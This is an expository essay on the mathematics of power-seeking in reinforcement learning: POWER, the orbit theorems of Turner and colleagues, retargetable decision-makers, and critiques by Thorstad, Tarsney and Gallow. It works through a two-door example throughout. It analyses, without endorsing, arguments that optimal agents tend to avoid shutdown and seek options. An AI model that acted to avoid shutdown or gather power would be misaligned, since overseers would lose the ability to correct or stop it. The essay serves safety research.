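# How the distribution of training goals or rewards determines which states look broadly valuable

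## Value averaged over many goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Much of the field relies on the concept of value, which is how much reward an agent can expect from its current state onward. Value depends on the agent's goal as well as its state. For example, a seat on the train to Lyon is valuable to a traveller going to Lyon but nearly worthless to anyone else.

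Some positions are good for a wide range of goals, and some are bad for nearly all of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives having money as an example of a good position and being physically restrained as an example of a bad one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a factory robot that spills paint, which sets back every objective that involves a clean floor.

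Calling a state good for many goals implies averaging its value over those goals, which requires deciding how much each goal counts. Theorems about whether optimal agents tend to seek power assume one kind of distribution over goals. Engineers who train an agent to reach any state on command draw its practice goals from another. Researchers sometimes assume yet another in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent trains without any reward and must then act immediately on whatever reward function it is given. The same state can have a high average value under one of these distributions and a mediocre one under another.

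### The standard model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. Later rewards are weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. For example, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value if $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 97% if $\gamma = 0.99$.

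Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes the value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ as the discounted sum of everything the agent expects to collect:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[R(s_t) \mid s_0 = s, \pi].$$

The optimal value $V_R^*(s)$ is the largest such sum that any policy achieves. For example, an agent that stays forever in a state with reward 1 gets a sum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

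Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent on many tasks, all of the form "reach state $g$". The reward and value functions both take the goal as an extra input. *Mollified Value Learning* (2026) writes the value as $V(s,g)$, which measures how well an agent that starts in $s$ does when its goal is $g$. This notation doesn't specify what counts as reaching $g$. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three common rules. With a persistent goal, the agent earns reward every time it is at $g$. With exact timing, it earns reward only if it is at $g$ on one particular step. With an opportunity window, it earns reward once, if it arrives before a deadline.

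They prove that the same policy need not be best under all three rules. The best policies can differ when the agent has to trade speed against reliability. In their example, the agent can cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or by a slower bridge. The rule also changes what $V(s,g)$ means. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) distinguishes between value as distance (how many steps to the goal, with the episode ending on arrival) and value as density (how much of its future the agent spends there). *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) shows that if the episode ends at the goal with a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 1$, the optimal value is the probability of reaching the goal.

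### Average optimal value and POWER

Suppose now that the reward function is uncertain, or that the agent will face many of them. A reward prior is a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, fixed before the actual task is known. Turner and colleagues define the average optimal value of a state as the mean, over this prior, of its optimal value for each reward function:

$$V_{\mathcal{D}}^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s)\right].$$

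The agent learns the reward function $R$ before choosing the best policy for it, so we take the maximum over policies for each $R$ and then average the results. A state scores well if it leaves the agent able to adapt to whichever reward function it gets. In what follows, a broadly valuable state is one with a high average optimal value under a stated reward prior.

As a measure of control, the quantity has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no say, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues repair both with a rescaled version that they call POWER:

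$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's reward and leaves a sum of future rewards, in which the reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. These weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent later collects, on the same scale as the rewards. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state with no exit has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

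A goal distribution is a particular kind of reward prior. Take the reward function that pays 1 at state $g$ and 0 everywhere else, and draw $g$ with probability $p(g)$. The average optimal value becomes

$$V_{\mathcal{D}}^*(s) = \sum_g p(g)\, V^*(s,g),$$

which is goal-conditioned value averaged over goals. Ollivier places goal-reaching among his reward priors in the same way, as rewards that are non-zero at a single state, although he scales up the reward at states that are rare in the training data. Modirshanechi and colleagues arrive from the other direction. They score an agent by its average success over goals drawn uniformly from all states, and their persistent-goal rule happens to leave out the starting state and to weight step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. So the best score available from a state, under that rule, is exactly its POWER under a uniform goal distribution. The literature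 on power-seeking and the literature on goal-reaching have been computing the same thing with different priors plugged in.

### Two doors

A small invented environment illustrates the role of the prior (its figures are calculated here from the definitions above). The agent starts at a fork, where one step takes it through door A into room A or through door B into room B. From room A it can step to either of two end states, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and from room B to any of four, $b_1$ to $b_4$. An end state is a state where the agent can stay forever, and in this environment it must. The agent also can't return from a room to the fork. Every move always succeeds, and $\gamma$ is close to 1 unless stated otherwise.

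From room A the agent moves to its preferred end state and collects that state's reward on every later step. The POWER of A is therefore the average, over the prior, of the larger of two rewards, and the POWER of B is the average of the largest of four. The POWER of the fork approaches the average of the largest of all six as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the one step spent in a room stops mattering.

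With a goal distribution over the six end states this becomes simpler still. Exactly one end state pays 1, so each room's POWER is the probability that the goal lies behind its door. (The three rules for "reaching" a goal agree here too, near $\gamma = 1$ and with time enough to arrive, since an agent that reaches an end state stays there. They would part ways if room A itself could be the goal: one brief visit satisfies an opportunity window in full and earns almost nothing under the persistent rule.)

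Let $q$ be the total probability of the goals behind door B. Then room B has POWER $q$, room A has $1-q$, and the fork has close to 1. With $q = 0.4$, room A ranks higher even though it offers half as many end states as room B. Room B ranks higher by 0.02 with $q = 0.51$ and by 0.8 with $q = 0.9$.

Those last two cases rank the states the same way but differ in contrast, the gap between the two states' average values. A contrast of 0.02 could easily be lost in the estimation error of a learned value function, while a contrast of 0.8 would be hard to miss. Comparing contrasts across priors requires a fixed reward scale, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the contrast by ten. Adding a positive constant to every reward leaves the contrast unchanged but pulls the ratio of the two averages towards 1.

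### What no prior can change

Under any distribution of reward functions, the best long-run outcome from the fork is, on average, at least as good as the best from either room. The agent can reach everything from the fork that it can reach from room A, by going through door A and carrying on. The best long-run outcome from the fork is therefore at least as good as the best from room A for every reward function, so it is also at least as good on average.

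The qualification about $\gamma$ is needed because the fork is one step further from the rewards than the rooms are. Suppose the prior assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 at $a_1$ and 0 everywhere else. Room A then has POWER 1 and the fork has POWER $\gamma$, which is 0.99 for a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.5 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any prior with bounded rewards, the fork's POWER falls short of a room's by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards, so the shortfall vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

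The difference between the fork and room A still depends on the prior. In the goal-distribution case, the fork's average value is higher than room A's by $q$, which is zero if every goal lies behind door A. Containment guarantees only that the fork's average value is never lower than room A's.

There is no such guarantee between the two rooms, because A and B share no end state. A ranks higher if the prior puts all its probability on $a_1$, and B ranks higher if it is all on $b_1$. The same argument applies whenever one state can't reach some end state that the other can. So when end states are reached with certainty, one state ranks at least as high as another under every prior exactly when it can reach every end state the other can.

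Economists met this problem earlier, when studying how people choose between menus from which they will later pick an item. In 1979 work that *Closure operators* (2022) takes up, Kreps introduced the idea that someone unsure of her future choices may prefer flexibility. This is essentially average optimal value, with the menu as the state and the uncertain future taste as the reward prior. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) considers menus of lotteries and defines one menu as dominating another when every decision-maker who knows her own utility would strictly prefer it. This relation is close to set containment, but weaker.

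Containment leaves most pairs of menus unranked, and the obvious way to rank them is to count items. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, give a precise justification for doing so. They look for the complete ranking whose choices differ least, in total, from those of the incomplete one, and for containment this is the ranking by number of items. But their measure suits cases where there is no prior reason to distinguish between the alternatives. It counts every disagreement equally, regardless of whether anybody wants the items on the longer menu. Ranking B above A because four is more than two uses the same method, and a prior that favours $a_1$ overturns that ranking.

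Turner and colleagues say that one state contains a copy of another's options if some swap of state labels turns the second state's possible futures into a subset of the first's. Room B contains a copy of room A because, if we swap the names of the two rooms, $a_1$ with $b_1$, and $a_2$ with $b_2$, everything the agent could do from A becomes something it can do from B. The agent still cannot reach $a_1$ itself from B, so having a copy of A's options does not make B at least as valuable as A under every reward function. In one of the paper's examples, a state with the larger set of options has an optimal value of zero because the reward function gives reward only at the two states available from the other state. The copy instead supports a claim about how many reassignments of rewards to states favour the larger set.

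Both relations occur in ordinary tasks. When a robot crosses a room with a vase in it, breaking the vase strictly reduces its options, because a robot with an intact vase can always break it later. This corresponds to comparing the fork with a room. An irreversible choice between separate futures corresponds to comparing one room with another, and Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common.

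Literal containment also compares the values of states, not the probability that moving to each is optimal. In one of the paper's environments, a northern route leads to three end states and a north-eastern route leads to two of the same three. Under independent uniform rewards and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the northern state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions.

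All of this assumes an agent that finds the best policy, which can be unrealistic. Turner and colleagues describe a fork much like the two doors, with 2 end states on the left and 3 on the right, but reaching two of the three on the right requires taking one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$ for each. In practice, an agent that explores at random will find both end states on the left and only one on the right. POWER is higher on the right for most priors, but the left is better for that agent. They also define a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent actually has, which seems more relevant for anything learned from data.

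The fork's place is settled, but the order of A and B depends on the prior over goals. Turner and colleagues allow any bounded prior, and point out that one concentrated on a dead end gives the dead end maximal POWER. Modirshanechi and colleagues assume a uniform distribution over goals for evaluation. Ollivier notes that the distribution of tasks an agent will face is usually unknown, and looks for priors uninformative enough to have a chance of covering it. A goal-conditioned training run has to draw its goals from some distribution, and that distribution fixes both the order of the two rooms and the contrast between them, whether or not anyone intended it to.

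## What the power theorems say about the reward distribution

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of reward prior. A prior concentrated on rewarding a dead-end state gives that state high POWER, even when it represents shutdown. They wanted to make precise the claim that shutdown has less POWER than a state with open options, but that claim cannot hold under every prior.

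The power theorems avoid this problem by comparing the two states under a family of priors, made by shuffling the rewards of the original prior.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Permuting a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which state gets which. Permuting a reward prior means applying the same reassignment to every reward function drawn from it. The orbit of a prior is the set of all priors that such reassignments produce. If a prior is concentrated on the shutdown state, its orbit contains one prior concentrated on each state in the environment. If a prior draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, its orbit contains only that prior, because reassigning the rewards leaves the prior unchanged.

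Turner and colleagues then imagine the members of an orbit voting on which of two states has strictly more POWER. A member under which the two states tie casts no vote. They define B as having at least as much POWER as A for most priors when, for every prior $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : \text{B has more POWER}\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : \text{A has more POWER}\}.$$

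The inequality has to hold separately in each orbit, so it requires no judgment about how likely one shape of prior is compared with another. But "most" is weaker here than in ordinary English. An orbit satisfies the definition even if its members split evenly between favoring A and favoring B, or if every member gives A and B equal POWER. The definition implies that at least half of each orbit's members give B at least as much POWER as A.

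By Proposition 6.6, if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most bounded priors, at every discount factor. The copy only has to include the smaller set's options that are strictly best for some reward function. For instance, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them, so the copy can omit alternating.

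If the larger set has one of these useful options left over after the copying, the reverse claim fails for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues show this by drawing rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. The orbit then has only one member, which gives the larger set strictly more POWER. With uniform draws in the two-door environment, room B's POWER is 4/5 and room A's is 2/3.

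The two doors are enough to follow the proof. Let $\phi$ swap the two rooms, exchanging $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. Suppose that room A has more POWER than room B under some prior $\mathcal{D}$. The proof then compares the rooms' POWER under the swapped prior $\phi\mathcal{D}$.

Room B can now reach two end states with the rewards that room A's end states used to have, plus $b_3$ and $b_4$. Its POWER is therefore at least what A's was. Room A can now reach only the rewards that $b_1$ and $b_2$ used to have, which are part of what B could reach before, so its POWER is at most what B's was. Putting these together gives

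$$\text{POWER}_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(A) \le \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(B) < \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(A) \le \text{POWER}_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(B).$$

So the swap turns every prior that favours A into one that favours B. It never turns two different priors into the same one, because swapping again recovers the original. Therefore, at least as many priors favour B as favour A.

### Fifteen versions of one goal distribution

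Suppose an engineer trains a goal-reaching agent in the two-door environment, and the practice goals fall on $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability 0.4 each and on $b_1$ to $b_4$ with probability 0.05 each. Room A then has POWER 0.8 and room B has 0.2 (the figures in this example were calculated for this report). After the swap from the proof, room A has 0.1 and room B has 0.9, so the chain of inequalities is 0.1 ≤ 0.2 < 0.8 ≤ 0.9.

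Shuffling the six probabilities over the six end states gives 15 versions of this distribution, one for each pair of end states that can get 0.4.

| Where the two likely goals lie | Versions | POWER of room A | POWER of room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behind door A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One behind each door | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both behind door B | 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Room B has more POWER in 14 of the 15 versions in the orbit. The only version that favours room A is the one the agent trains on. Proposition 6.6 holds here by a wide margin, but using it to predict which room this agent values more would give the wrong answer, by a contrast of 0.6. This is consistent with the proposition, because it concerns the whole orbit and the engineer uses only one member of it.

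Averaged over all 15 versions, room A has POWER 1/3 and room B has 2/3. A uniform distribution over the six end states gives the same figures, and so would any other six starting probabilities once averaged this way. Averaging over an orbit removes all information about which end states the original distribution favored, so the result depends only on how many end states each room can reach.

Strictly, the definition requires shuffling rewards over all nine states, including the fork and the two rooms, which gives an orbit of 1,260 members. Room B has more POWER in 905 of them, room A has more in 265, and the two tie in 90. Room B's share drops from 93% to 72%, mainly because many of the new versions put a likely goal on the fork or on one of the rooms, where it adds nothing to either room's POWER. The choice of which states to shuffle can therefore change the size of a majority considerably,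 even when the same room keeps it.

The vote also compares only two states at a time. Add a third door, C, with three end states behind it, and put all the probability on a single goal. Shuffling over the nine end states gives nine versions. C has more POWER than A in three versions and less in two. B has more than C in four and less in three. But most versions do not rank the rooms by number of options, with A lowest, then C, then B. Even allowing ties, that ranking holds only in the four versions where the goal lies behind door B. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the priors under which one comparison holds need not be those under which the next holds.

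They point out in another footnote that the voting analogy gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice.

### Where optimal agents end up

Proposition 6.6 applies only if the copy matches in timing as well as structure. Suppose a corridor separates room B from its end states, so the agent needs two steps to reach $b_1$ but only one to reach $a_1$. Then no relabelling of states turns A's options into some of B's, so the proposition does not apply. Turner and colleagues concede that symmetries this exact are hard to satisfy.

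They avoid the problem by setting $\gamma = 1$, where only the long-run average reward matters and time spent in the corridor doesn't affect it. They describe each option by the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. An agent that settles in an end state eventually spends all its time there, and one that circles between two states spends half its time in each. If one state's long-run options contain a copy of another's (again counting only those that are strictly best for some reward function), the first state has at least as much POWER as the second at $\gamma = 1$ for most bounded priors. POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so if one state has strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ under a given prior, it also has more when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

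Theorem 6.13 is about optimal behaviour rather than POWER. It applies to two sets of long-run options available to the agent when one set contains a copy of the other and neither shares any states with the rest of the agent's useful options. For most priors, the larger set is then at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal option. The condition about shared states ensures that the swap used in the proof changes nothing else. At the fork, with one goal at a time, the probability that it is optimal to end up behind a door equals the POWER of the room behind it, so the 15 versions again split 14 to 1.

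Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state. If the agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for most priors, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in any given one of them. With a third such state, the reverse does not hold.

Their claim about shutdown rests on this result. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. The corollary is weaker for states the agent can leave. It implies that optimal robots tend not to idle forever in one exact spot in the middle of a room, though they may well drive across it. In Pac-Man, a player standing next to a ghost can step left and reach a single "game over" state, or go another way and keep thousands of long-run options. Most reward functions over the game's states favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing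 like the game's real scoring.

The theory is consistent with a prior that favours shutdown, as in the example from the start. Let $a_1$ be the shutdown state, and suppose the prior puts all its probability on $a_1$ being optimal. Relabelling the six end states gives six versions of this prior, counting the original. Shutdown is optimal under the original, but the other five versions each favour a different end state.

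The engineer's goal distribution behaves differently, but even there, ending up at $a_1$ is optimal with probability 0.4 and ending up elsewhere with probability 0.6. Ending up at $a_1$ is less likely to be optimal than ending up elsewhere in all 15 versions. A skewed prior can reverse the order of the two rooms and still agree with the corollary about every individual end state.

### Reversible steps limit the prior's influence

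Some pairs of states have nearly equal POWER whatever the prior. Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5 that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one certain step, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

$$|\text{POWER}(s) - \text{POWER}(s')| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

This is the earlier limit on the fork's shortfall, applied in both directions because the agent can always step from the worse state to the better one.

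Suppose we add a doorway between room A and room B and keep the engineer's goal distribution. An agent in room A reaches four-fifths of the goals directly and the rest one step late, so its POWER is $0.8 + 0.2\gamma$. From room B it is $0.2 + 0.8\gamma$. The difference in POWER between the rooms is $0.6(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.006 for a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.3 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$. Without the doorway it was 0.6 at any discount factor. The doorway cuts the difference to a hundredth for the patient agent because starting in the wrong room now delays it by only one step.

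The bound loosens as the states get farther apart. If each state is $k$ steps from the other, repeating the argument gives a bound of $(c-b)(1-\gamma^k)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring states can differ by at most 0.01, but states 50 steps apart can differ by up to 0.39. So in a large maze the choice of prior can matter a lot even though the agent can retrace every step. The prior has the most influence where the agent can't undo a step, or where its horizon is short compared with the distance back.

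### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents rarely find the best policy, but the proof of Proposition 6.6 needs optimality only to ensure that the swap turns every case that favours A into a case that favours B. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) builds a more general theory on that property alone.

The result concerns any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. By the same counting argument, every orbit then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

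Turner and Tadepalli also work out how large the majority must be, which the earlier paper had left open. Suppose $n$ different permutations each turn parameters favouring A into parameters favouring B, and no two of the resulting parameters coincide. Each parameter that favours A then has $n$ counterparts of its own that favour B. So in every orbit, the parameters favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least $n$ to 1, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters favour B or favour neither.

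Door B's end states include two separate copies of A's pair, $b_1$ with $b_2$ and $b_3$ with $b_4$, so $n = 2$ and the guaranteed share is 2/3. A prior concentrated on one goal gives exactly this minimum, with four versions favoring B and two favoring A. The engineer's distribution, at 14 to 1, is far above it.

Turner argues in his dissertation that the vast majority of objective functions favour plans that avoid shutdown. The original theorems guarantee this for only half of each orbit, and that half can include ties. Extending the guarantee to a vast majority requires a large $n$, meaning an environment where the options open to a surviving agent contain very many copies of what shutdown offers. Turner thinks that the more power there is to gain, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek it.

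Many different decision procedures are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes, death and two kinds of fruit, and assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible ways. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six cases. So does one that minimises utility, since minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks outcomes at random but exponentially favours those with higher utility, survives with a probability of at least 0.993 in four cases and 0.007 in the other two.

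The last agent in the table is a satisficer, which picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 3. It is certain to survive in two of the six cases in the orbit and has an even chance in the other four. This still counts as a tendency to survive, because no case favours death. The general theorem covers any procedure that chooses using only the expected utilities of the available options. It doesn't cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its utilities, because permuting the utilities doesn't change what that agent does.

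For agents that learn, retargetability depends on exploration. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure across many rooms and rarely scores. They assign a reward to each possible screen and consider which screen is showing after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that finds the best final screen leaves the room under most assignments of rewards. The assignments under which it leaves outnumber those under which it stays by a factor of at least the ratio of outside screens to inside screens, rounded down.

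Real learning algorithms may not behave this way. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room under any of the reward functions considered. Changing the rewards can't make it leave, so it is not retargetable in this sense. Go-Explore, a 2021 method designed for games like this one, probably is. "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so will show stronger tendencies to seek power. Limited exploration also matters in the two-door example, where an agent that never learned to open door B ends up behind door A in all 15 versions of the goal distribution, whatever the POWER of the rooms.

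The prediction also depends on what the permutation shuffles. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only opening move in Montezuma's Revenge that doesn't get the player killed. Under most assignments of rewards to the five available moves, an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward chooses one of the other four and dies. An agent that cares about final outcomes mostly picks the ladder, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond it. The counting argument is valid in both cases but gives opposite predictions about the ladder. If the reward depends only on which of four kinds of item the player carries, the permutation shuffles just four weights.

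Turner and Tadepalli's definitions also allow a restricted set of parameters, so implausible reward functions can be excluded, but every permutation used in the argument must then take one admissible parameter to another. If all 15 versions of the engineer's goal distribution are admissible, the majority for room B still holds. If the only admissible distribution is the one the engineer uses, no swap stays within the set, and the theorem can't be used to predict which room the agent will prefer.

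## Whether all relabelled rewards deserve equal weight

The orbit theorems count how many relabelled versions of a reward prior favour the state with more options. Predicting what one trained agent will do requires a probability for each version, and the count is a poor substitute for those probabilities if a few versions are far more likely than the rest.

The inference from the theorems to "a trained agent will probably prefer option-rich states" rests on four premises:

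1. The environment has the right symmetry, so most relabellings of any reward function favour the option-rich state.
2. Training gives the agent a goal that a reward function can represent.
3. The agent pursues its goal well enough that a different goal would take it somewhere else.
4. The relabellings that favour the option-poor state are not much more likely than those that favour the option-rich one.

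The premise that a highly intelligent system would have goals is open to doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why such a system should have desires at all when most existing technology works without any, though he grants the premise to see what follows. Most of the dispute is about relative likelihood.

Exactly equal likelihood is more than the inference needs. In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, each reward function that favours A has $n$ counterparts of its own that favour B. Suppose no reward function that favours A is more than $k$ times as likely as any of its counterparts. Adding up the probabilities gives

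$$P(\text{goal favours A}) \le \frac{k}{n}\, P(\text{goal favours B})$$

(own arithmetic, like the two-door figures below). B therefore remains the better bet as long as $k$ is smaller than $n$.

Turner and colleagues ask whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. If each permutation leads to a different reward function, B remains more likely to be favoured until something makes the A-favouring versions a million times likelier than their counterparts. Twenty independent yes-or-no design choices could do this if each doubled the odds in favour of A, since twenty doublings multiply the odds by just over a million.

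A single fact can also reverse a conclusion based on counting. Only one version in 15 favours room A, but anyone who has read the engineer's training script knows that the agent trains on that version.

Turner and colleagues defend equal weighting only as a starting point. They argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. They concede that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about designers may well be true, but theorems about orbits can't establish it.

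### Simpler rewards may be likelier

One alternative to equal weights is a simplicity prior. It gives a reward function less probability the longer its shortest description is, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. People tend to write reward functions as short programs rather than pick an arbitrary number for each of a billion states.

Relabelling doesn't preserve simplicity. "One point whenever the floor is clean" takes a line to write, but after a random shuffle of the states, the shortest description of the same rewards is usually about as long as a list of the rewarded states. If each extra bit of description halves a reward function's probability, then one whose description is twenty bits shorter than those of its relabelled versions is about as probable as a million of them combined.

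A simplicity prior can be used in the definition of POWER like any other prior, but it is hard to know in advance which states it will favour. The goal "one point for being switched off" has a short description, but so do many goals that an agent can achieve only while it is running.

In the two-door environment, suppose every task is to reach one end state, described by naming the room and then the end state. Naming the room takes one bit, then choosing between $a_1$ and $a_2$ takes one more, while choosing among $b_1$ to $b_4$ takes two more. Halving the probability for each bit gives 1/4 to each end state behind door A and 1/8 to each one behind door B, so both rooms have POWER 1/2 even though room B has two more end states. If the description instead picks from a flat list of all six end states, the goals are equally likely and room B has POWER 2/3. A simplicity prior therefore depends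 on how its description language groups states.

### Designers and the meaning of "most"

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the theorems designer-neutral, meaning they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. He wants to know what is likely given the choices those people will actually make. He thinks that without this information, the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment.

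His analogy is a person who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. In most permutations of these acts' true moral values, helping is not the best act (if the four values all differ, it is best in only 6 of 24). But nobody concludes from this that a person with moderate moral understanding will probably mug, insult or murder her.

Thorstad also distinguishes two readings of "most". On the internal reading, the claim concerns the agent's own uncertainty about its reward. But an agent that maximises expected reward has already accounted for that uncertainty, so it has no reason to consider permutations as well. On the external reading, the claim is that designers or circumstances could easily have given the agent a permuted reward instead. Only the external reading supports a forecast, and it assumes that designers have very loose control over the rewards they set.

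Thorstad extends the argument to an environment where a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland, counting sheep, but can't leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most relabellings favour entering it. One response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this response, but it gives up equal weighting, because most relabellings assign those similar states very different rewards. The other response is to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless.

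Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an argument for concern that depends less on the theorems. Its premises are that power-seeking is a default tendency, that intelligence guarantees no particular goals, and that aligning an agent is hard. It concludes that designers shouldn't be extremely confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

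This is a reasonable reply to a demand for proof that catastrophe is likely, but it makes the argument depend mostly on alignment being hard. Tarsney himself thinks it unclear whether alignment will be hard, and says he has given no argument that real agents' goals will be anything close to random.

### Ignorance does not pick out one prior

Tarsney treats permutation symmetry as a description of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect one outcome to have higher utility than another, so they should consider each assignment of utilities as likely as any of its permutations. He also requires that every region of possible utility functions have positive probability and that the agent almost surely not be indifferent between all outcomes.

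In the two-door example, suppose the prior gives all relabelled rewards equal weight and the agent's favourite end state is never tied. Each of the six end states is then equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent goes through door B with probability 2/3, whatever the prior's shape is otherwise.

The shape of the distribution matters when the agent must choose between lotteries. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With six outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other five equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/8 and leaves the other five at 1/8 each.

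Suppose first that the agent is easy to please, with utility 1 for five of the outcomes and 0 for the sixth. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, against 7/8 for raising a good one. Now suppose it is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest. Raising that outcome gives it 3/8, against 1/5 for ruling out one of the others. If every outcome is equally likely to be the exceptional one, both priors are symmetric, yet they make opposite predictions with certainty. (These two priors rule out most utility functions, but Tarsney notes that priors meeting all his conditions can come as close to them as one likes.)

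Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices under every symmetric prior. Counting permutations doesn't help choose between these priors, because permuting a symmetric prior leaves it unchanged. A forecaster has to know something about the process that generates the goals, such as whether it tends to produce agents with one overriding aim or agents that are content with most things.

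His firmer results concern literal containment. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the smaller set of lotteries also lies inside the larger one without touching its boundary, the agent almost surely chooses the larger. Neither proof uses symmetry. Equal weighting is needed only when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as room B does with room A.

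This is why Tarsney expects the theory to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in that position can bring about every outcome available from any other position, so no other position is better for any goal. He expects the theory to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power carries risks and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life.

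Gallow is more sceptical, even though he grants that desires are random. He acknowledges the worry that training an agent for a task makes a desire to do that task likelier than others, then sets it aside. He also shows that counting desires can't determine which of two acts is likelier. Whenever the acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, so the comparison requires a probability distribution over desires.

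Given a distribution, Gallow finds that a rational agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, partly because a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take a long time and he might fail.

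Tarsney and Gallow disagree most directly about survival. Tarsney argues that an agent that stays alive can usually get the same lottery over outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing, so surviving keeps that lottery available. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. It fails if the agent cares about being switched off as such, or if staying alive uses up something it wants. Gallow accepts that there is a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but thinks it favours survival only in particular decisions. That seems right when the agent has to give up something it wants in order to survive.

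### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces the full orbit with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is optimal in each state it visited during training. This excludes goals that would have led to different behaviour in training.

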